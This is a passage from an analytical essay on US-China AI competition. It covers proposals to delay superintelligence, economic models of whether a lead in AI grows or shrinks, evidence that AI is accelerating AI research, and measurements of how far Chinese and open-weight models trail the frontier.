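AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the plan Kokotajlo wrote with five colleagues, relies much less on trust. It lays out a scenario called Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

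The two governments would start with advanced AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them, all in places that the United States or China can control or strongly influence. The governments would tell these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send new and existing chips to data centres that both sides could inspect.

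Each country would also give the other the ability to shut down its AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and use chips that needed regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put data centres in Canada. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is more dependable than MAIM in one respect, because each side would deliberately make itself vulnerable instead of hoping that its rival's security stayed weak.

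If the deal worked, neither country could become a singleton by winning a race. But together they would have some of a singleton's power, much like the alliance Aschenbrenner proposes.

The "dry tinder" in Forethought's title is the potential for very rapid progress that would build up while the deal held AI back. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion could be much faster than if there had never been a deal. Forethought considers this a small drawback for someone who thinks an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, but a large one for someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an explosion anyway.

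A country might also cheat. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan says that even if the cheaters had competently diverted chips in advance, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal, and would struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research without inspectors noticing. This is a good answer as long as superintelligence requires a lot of computing power, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve, and the plan would publish those improvements.

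Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though either country could refuse. He also thinks vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A country with hidden submarines can wait out a false alarm because it can still retaliate later, but a country that might lose its data centres within minutes has a reason to strike first. Losing chips is much less terrible than losing cities, so leaders might be calmer, unless they believed that whoever still had chips the next day would be the first to build superintelligence.

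## Whether a lead grows or shrinks

A country that expects to catch up with the leader in AI has much less reason to start a war over the lead than one that expects to fall further behind every year. Rivals have usually eroded technological leads by copying the technology, so anyone who expects a lead in AI to keep growing has to explain why AI would be different. One possible explanation is economic growth that feeds on itself, and another is AI that speeds up AI research.

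### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by becoming so much richer than everyone else that no one could compete with it.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that AGI could make growth accelerate, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

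He illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets the strength of the feedback. A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. If the leader starts with an output of 60, the rest of the world starts with 40, and k is 1/600, the leader grows by 10 per cent a year at first and the rest of the world by 6.7 per cent.

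| Year | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | about 118 | 98% |

If all output had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60 per cent. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year ten, so it cannot describe a real economy for that long. Davidson's argument requires only that output double every couple of years at some point. He thinks it could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

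The rest of the world reaches an output of 60 in year five, so it follows the leader's path exactly five years behind. The equation therefore assumes the constant lag that Kokotajlo came to doubt. If the others cut their lag to one year by year nine, they would produce 300 and the leader's share would be 67 per cent instead of 86. But to keep the leader's share at 67 per cent until year 9.9, they would have to cut the lag to about five weeks.

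### Trade and copying

The first objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would start with three-quarters and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

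The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output between them. Davidson thinks the United States could also pass half alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third of theirs to eight-thirds, the American share would rise from 25 per cent to 73 per cent. The share itself could not grow eightfold, since that would take it past 100 per cent.

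No country is self-sufficient, however. Advanced chips are made in many steps across different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make more chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's remaining output, and it could threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or reduce its trade gradually. If output was doubling every year or faster, he thinks growth would soon make up for the lost output.

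That may be too optimistic. In his equation the growth rate depends on output, so cutting output to a third also cuts growth to a third. If the leader in the example took this loss at the start and could not quickly replace the missing industries, its output would take 30 years to explode instead of ten. If it waited until year nine, it would need three more years instead of one. Waiting would shorten the delay but give the others nine years to copy the leader's technology.

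Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies others had already invented. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that performance improved with more computing at the time of use. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model they can buy access to, or take apart a robot to see how it works.

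He expects a lot of copying because AI is worth most when people combine it with factories, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. German workers might use instructions from an American AI to build better robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might even get most of the profit.

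The American government could ban such sales, but a ban would make the country poorer and might drive customers to Chinese AI companies. It would also have to cover sales to friendly democracies, which many Americans would dislike. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might impose the ban anyway. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries together.

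Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so all 51 might prefer never to start. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second answer is more persuasive, because allies who all support democracy can still disagree about who should be in charge.

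Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. Even if one did, its lead might not last, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson thinks it could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources first, though a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of them.

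### RAND's model of a growing lead

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so it cannot show how much copying would stop a lead from growing. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models both copying and the feedback that makes a lead grow. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that widens through its own feedback until rivals can no longer catch up.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Technology is how good a bloc's AI is, deployment is how widely its economy uses that AI, and hardware is its capacity to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means equality. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

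change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each λ term is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink by itself. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI and the gap grows, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it more widely (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

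When hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves the AI and better AI encourages more use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. A lead can therefore grow without an intelligence explosion, even while rivals copy the technology. If λx is positive, the lead always grows.

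When there is too little hardware to run all the AI that the leader wants to use, extra deployment has to wait for more hardware. If investment responds quickly, the lead then grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this feedback loop, the leader earns more money, buys more hardware, uses more AI and learns from using it, which helps it earn still more. Sytsma calls this a "hardware moat" because a hardware shortage that slows everyone can still protect whoever can afford to expand fastest.

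Three of Sytsma's cases illustrate the two conditions. In the "scaling wall", gaps close quickly and the feedback between use and improvement is weak. In the "development flywheel", gaps close almost as quickly, but the feedback is very strong. The "stable gap" is in between.

| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead shrinks |
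| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, lead grows | 0.09 > 0.02, lead grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead grows | 0.01 < 0.015, lead shrinks |

In the stable gap case, only the shortage of hardware prevents the lead from growing. In the flywheel case, a shortage only slows the growth. The gap would double about every four and a half years, instead of about once a year with plentiful hardware.

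Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling of a gap squares the ratio between the leader's productivity and its rival's. A leader that is 1.65 times as productive as its rival becomes 2.7 times as productive after one doubling, 7.4 times after two and 55 times after three. Nothing in Sytsma's model makes copying easier as the gap grows. According to the report, adding such an effect could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap.

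### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start was between three months and two years, and each simulation covered 20 years.

In about 21 per cent of the runs the blocs converged. In about 51 per cent the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. In the remaining 28 per cent the blocs diverged slowly, with the leader on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. In this model, whether a lead grows depends on the feedback, and the length of the head start mainly affects how soon the gap becomes extreme.

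Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 relied on reinvestment in hardware. Only two relied on the development flywheel alone, because a leader expanding its use of AI usually ran short of hardware. According to Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

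Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" would restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its research and construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" would limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years, among runs that were otherwise heading for one.

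| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, without one | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without one | 10% | 15% | 19% |

The interventions did poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they were small. Even strong denial lowered λx by only 0.06, while λx could be as high as 0.5, so denial could rarely turn a self-reinforcing lead into a shrinking one. A policy that shut down the leader's largest data centres might do much better, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

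Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the intelligence explosion runs, in which strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it started early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked almost equally well at a range of early starting points and, at a fivefold income gap, succeeded three times as often as weak denial. To deny the leader anything, the follower would also need enough control over the chip supply chain.

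### Why the results are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws included an intelligence explosion by assumption, which always leads to divergence in the model. The results therefore don't show a 51 per cent chance that one bloc becomes 100 times as rich as another.

The upper limit of 0.50 depends on three assumptions. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting advantage after copying. The third assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is how much of a lead lasts once others can copy it.

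The chance of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the range, as a rough calculation shows. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78 per cent) ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5 per cent). Someone who gave a positive λx a 20 per cent chance, and accepted the rest of the model, would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent.

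The other ranges also make divergence more likely. Sytsma drew β and ρ from between 0 and 1 because there was no historical evidence for either, so their product averages 0.25. When λx is negative, λxλz averages only about 0.03, so most draws with a negative λx would diverge if hardware were plentiful.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that people can keep it under control. It leaves out alliances and armed forces, and it measures income rather than power. It can show which kinds of feedback could make a lead grow, but not how strong that feedback is. The best evidence of its strength comes from the companies where AI already does some of the research.

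### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's AI model Claude writes most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also describes a test of research judgement in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

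When AI writes most of the code, research speeds up by less than coding does. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doing it instantly would only double the researcher's speed. The remaining work then becomes the bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the bottleneck at Anthropic is now human code review. But Anthropic also reports that contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

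OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar mix of heavy use and human control. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. The number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, which could explain some of the increase. People intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

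METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the best attempt to measure the overall effect. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

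These figures are very uncertain. METR's main estimate was 1.9, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

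Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In a report in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The public wording made the speed-up sound smaller than it was, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

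*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that the acceleration may instead be a one-off gain from training models to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced these reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents then because they were not good enough. Anthropic may have had the same gain about a year later. If AI had caused a further acceleration on top of that one, frontier progress should now be about four times as fast as before 2024, and it is not.

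Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models and the changes in training that came with them. This makes nostalgebraist's account plausible, but METR saw internal evidence that he had not seen. Both explanations could be partly right, since METR thought other factors had contributed in late 2025.

### A sudden improvement in pretraining

Pretraining loss, a different measure, shows a much sharper acceleration at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in November to help developers agree on shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,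 2026) calculates from the results for 13 models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, which is seven times as fast.

This does not mean that the models are getting more capable seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability do not show the break that appears in the loss data.

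It is also unclear whether AI caused the improvement. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 in much the same way, which fits the timing. The acceleration that Cotra and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research, since OpenAI may instead have been catching up on work it had been unable to use.

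### Would a shortage of compute slow it down?

Even if AI is speeding up research, the effect might soon level off because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas would have to wait if there were only enough chips for ten experiments.

A simple formula shows how this could limit progress. Suppose a fraction f of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes all the other work s times as fast:

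overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

If AI cannot speed up a fraction f of the work, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ f, however good the AI becomes. The limit is 2.5 if f is 0.4 and 10 if f is 0.1. Both values are compatible with AI having doubled the pace of progress so far. AI would have to be doing the rest of the work six times as fast if f is 0.4, but only 2.25 times as fast if f is 0.1.

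Drawing on METR's findings, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute did not grow any faster. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without more compute. It does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. Some advances may also depend on algorithms that work only at a larger scale, which researchers could not discover without more compute.

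Davidson concludes that the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that one may still not happen. He greatly raised his estimate of how much research labour better AI provides, but only slightly raised his estimate of how far extra labour can make up for limited compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, and a year is too short to settle what would happen in a full intelligence explosion.

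Compute already appears to be scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them in the experiments it analysed fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. They evidently wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed.

A compute bottleneck would also hinder a small project, but it would not necessarily keep large rivals close together. In Sytsma's model, a leader can still widen its lead when hardware is scarce if its AI earns enough money to keep buying more hardware than anyone else.

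### Faster research does not always widen a lead

METR measured how fast one company was improving, not whether it was pulling ahead of the others. If AI makes every leading company's research twice as fast, and rivals copy one another twice as fast, the lag and the doubling time both halve, so the capability ratio stays the same. For λx to be positive, the leader must gain more from its better AI than its followers gain from theirs.

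A company could do this by using its best models internally for months before selling them. It would also have to keep its methods secret. Anthropic evidently thinks secrecy is worthwhile, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

If nostalgebraist is right, however, Anthropic recently caught up with OpenAI. OpenAI found a better way to train models and dominated the frontier for a while, then Anthropic made a similar improvement about a year later and overtook it. This pattern could change if AI takes over more of the research, but a speed-up at Anthropic alone is not enough to show that it has changed. Researchers would need to compare speed-ups at a leader and a follower over the same months, including both companies' unreleased models.

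## How large the leads are in 2026

Outsiders cannot easily compare how much AI speeds up research at different companies, but they can test the models those companies release. By that measure, the top American companies were close together in early December 2026, and the best Chinese and open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it.

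### How to measure a lag

How long a follower will need to catch up is a forecast, so most estimates look back instead and ask when the leader was where the follower is now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the formula:

gap = D − T

D is the date the follower released its model, and T is the first date when a closed model scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Anthropic had reached 177 days earlier.

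Raschka also calculated how far behind several models were on the day their developers published the weights:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
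| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day and drops when a follower releases a better model. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind at release, the lag ranges from two to six months and averages four. Lags at release are therefore shorter than average lags.

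The length of a lead can also depend on whether we look back or ahead. Suppose a follower is 7 points behind a leader that has been gaining 14 points a year. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but if the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's current level.

### The leading American companies

The smallest gaps are between American companies, and the leader often changes. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its May 2026 data, the record for the highest ECI score passed between Google and OpenAI three times from December 2025 to March 2026. The record Google set in February lasted two weeks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, the first model to reach its score had come out 56 days earlier.

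Even the ranking is uncertain. OpenAI's best released model scored about three points higher than Anthropic's that spring, but the plausible range for each score was more than ten points wide.

By December, Anthropic was ahead on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (Qi [祁], 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three companies. Any one of them that wanted to dominate the world would have two strong rivals in the United States, however far behind China was.

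### Open-weight models

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of many recalculations from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

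The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. It averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is equivalent to almost seven months of progress. Six months is therefore a better estimate of how long open-weight models take to match the leaders on this index.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Mozilla advocates for open models, but its estimate is similar to Epoch AI's, which makes the same comparison. Despite the headline, neither estimate measures China's overall lag, because both leave out Chinese models that are not open.

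The lag also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, the best open-weight model matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, the same model got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The second result is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind, but long tasks are closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

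Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly.

### Why benchmarks disagree

A benchmark that is too easy can make two unequal models look the same. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the ECI allows for this. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores respond to capability. In the usual form of this model,

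expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose one model is 5 points more capable than another and the slope is 0.2. On a benchmark whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability, the two should score 50 and 73 per cent. On a benchmark 30 points easier, they should score 99.8 and 99.9 per cent, so the gap almost disappears.

Companies also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it reported results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. In Epoch AI's early tests of advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 was behind an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

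By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The Intelligence Index gives a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks, so it may be a good guide to everyday usefulness, but the ECI is a better guide to general capability.

Artificial Analysis changed the Intelligence Index in late October, adding harder tasks and more private questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scored 47 points, 18 behind the leader. The drop fits Epoch AI's warning that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. It does not show that Moonshot fell behind in October, since only the test had changed.

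### The United States and China

Every model that set a record on the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average over that period, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Open-weight models as a group were only about three months behind over nearly the same period, probably in part because Meta, an American company, made some of the best ones.

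*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). This forecast does not contradict the four-month estimate, which describes an actual gap in early 2026.

In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would take 7 to 10.6 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected users on 7 April. The forecast can already be partly checked against the later Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimated was almost as capable as Mythos Preview. Judging from Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, about seven months after the release of Mythos Preview. That is at the short end of the forecast, though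 the Progress Index may rate Kimi more favourably than the ECI does.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) takes as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Moonshot had published no hacking results, so Kimi K3's scores did not show that Amodei was wrong.

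### How followers catch up

In 2025, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with so much less compute stay close to the leaders.

Developers behind the leader can copy published ideas, or work out what it did from very little information. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. The leader keeps improving during that time, so copying alone is unlikely to eliminate the lag.

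Hiring also spreads knowledge between the leading labs and their followers, in both directions. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, so the leaders can attract talent from their followers.

A country with enough chips can run the best open-weight model as soon as its developer publishes it, so its AI need not lag the frontier by much more than that model does. The leaders also benefit from open-weight releases. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. Countries that are behind could lose this way of catching up if companies stopped publishing their weights, and in April Epoch AI noted signs that Alibaba was moving in that direction.

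Theft could have the largest effect, because a copy of the weights would give the thief the leader's model at once. Harris and Harris warn about Chinese spying, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much of China's progress comes from it.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation requires only access to the stronger model. A developer can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI calls the evidence on distillation's value "patchy" but guesses that it can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold. A fourfold reduction would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in compute to 2.5-fold.

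The savings from distillation have limits. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. A much smaller model distilled from it, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent. Followers also still have to do reinforcement learning to make their models reason well on a wide range of tasks.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

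Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found developers training their models on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation, in increasingly sophisticated ways. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

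The evidence fits the less dramatic view better. Distillation clearly helps, but Chinese companies have also done their own difficult engineering. Gul notes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese companies might also have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index because it is easier to follow than to lead, or because they trained for the kinds of tasks the index tests.

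### What slows them down

American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences to stop those companies from renting large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. The article also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

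That change would raise Moonshot's average lag from five months to eight if each new model were still two months behind at release. China's overall lag would rise less if other companies released good models in between, and Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models. Z.AI has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims is as good as models about three or four times its size.

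Anthropic has lobbied for stricter controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company blamed unauthorized distillation for China's rapid progress. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, but the delays at Z.AI suggest that such restrictions work to some extent.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

All these lags compare released models, but the leaders may have better ones that only their staff can use. The best evidence of this is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic employees could use from 24 February, 42 days before its limited release and 105 days before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The hidden lead may therefore have been about three and a half months, although scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been the one Anthropic later released.

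Followers also use their models before releasing them, so the lag between internal models is

lag at release + time the leader held its model − time the follower held its own

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the Anthropic model it matched. If Anthropic had held its model for 105 days before release, and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30, the real lag would have been 139 days.

One model is not enough to establish a typical figure, and companies have reasons to keep such dates secret. But American companies probably hold their models longer before release than Chinese companies do. scaling01 estimates that their more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap, and the US government now asks for a month's access to advanced models before release. These delays make Chinese companies look closer than they are.

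### Have the leads grown since 2024?

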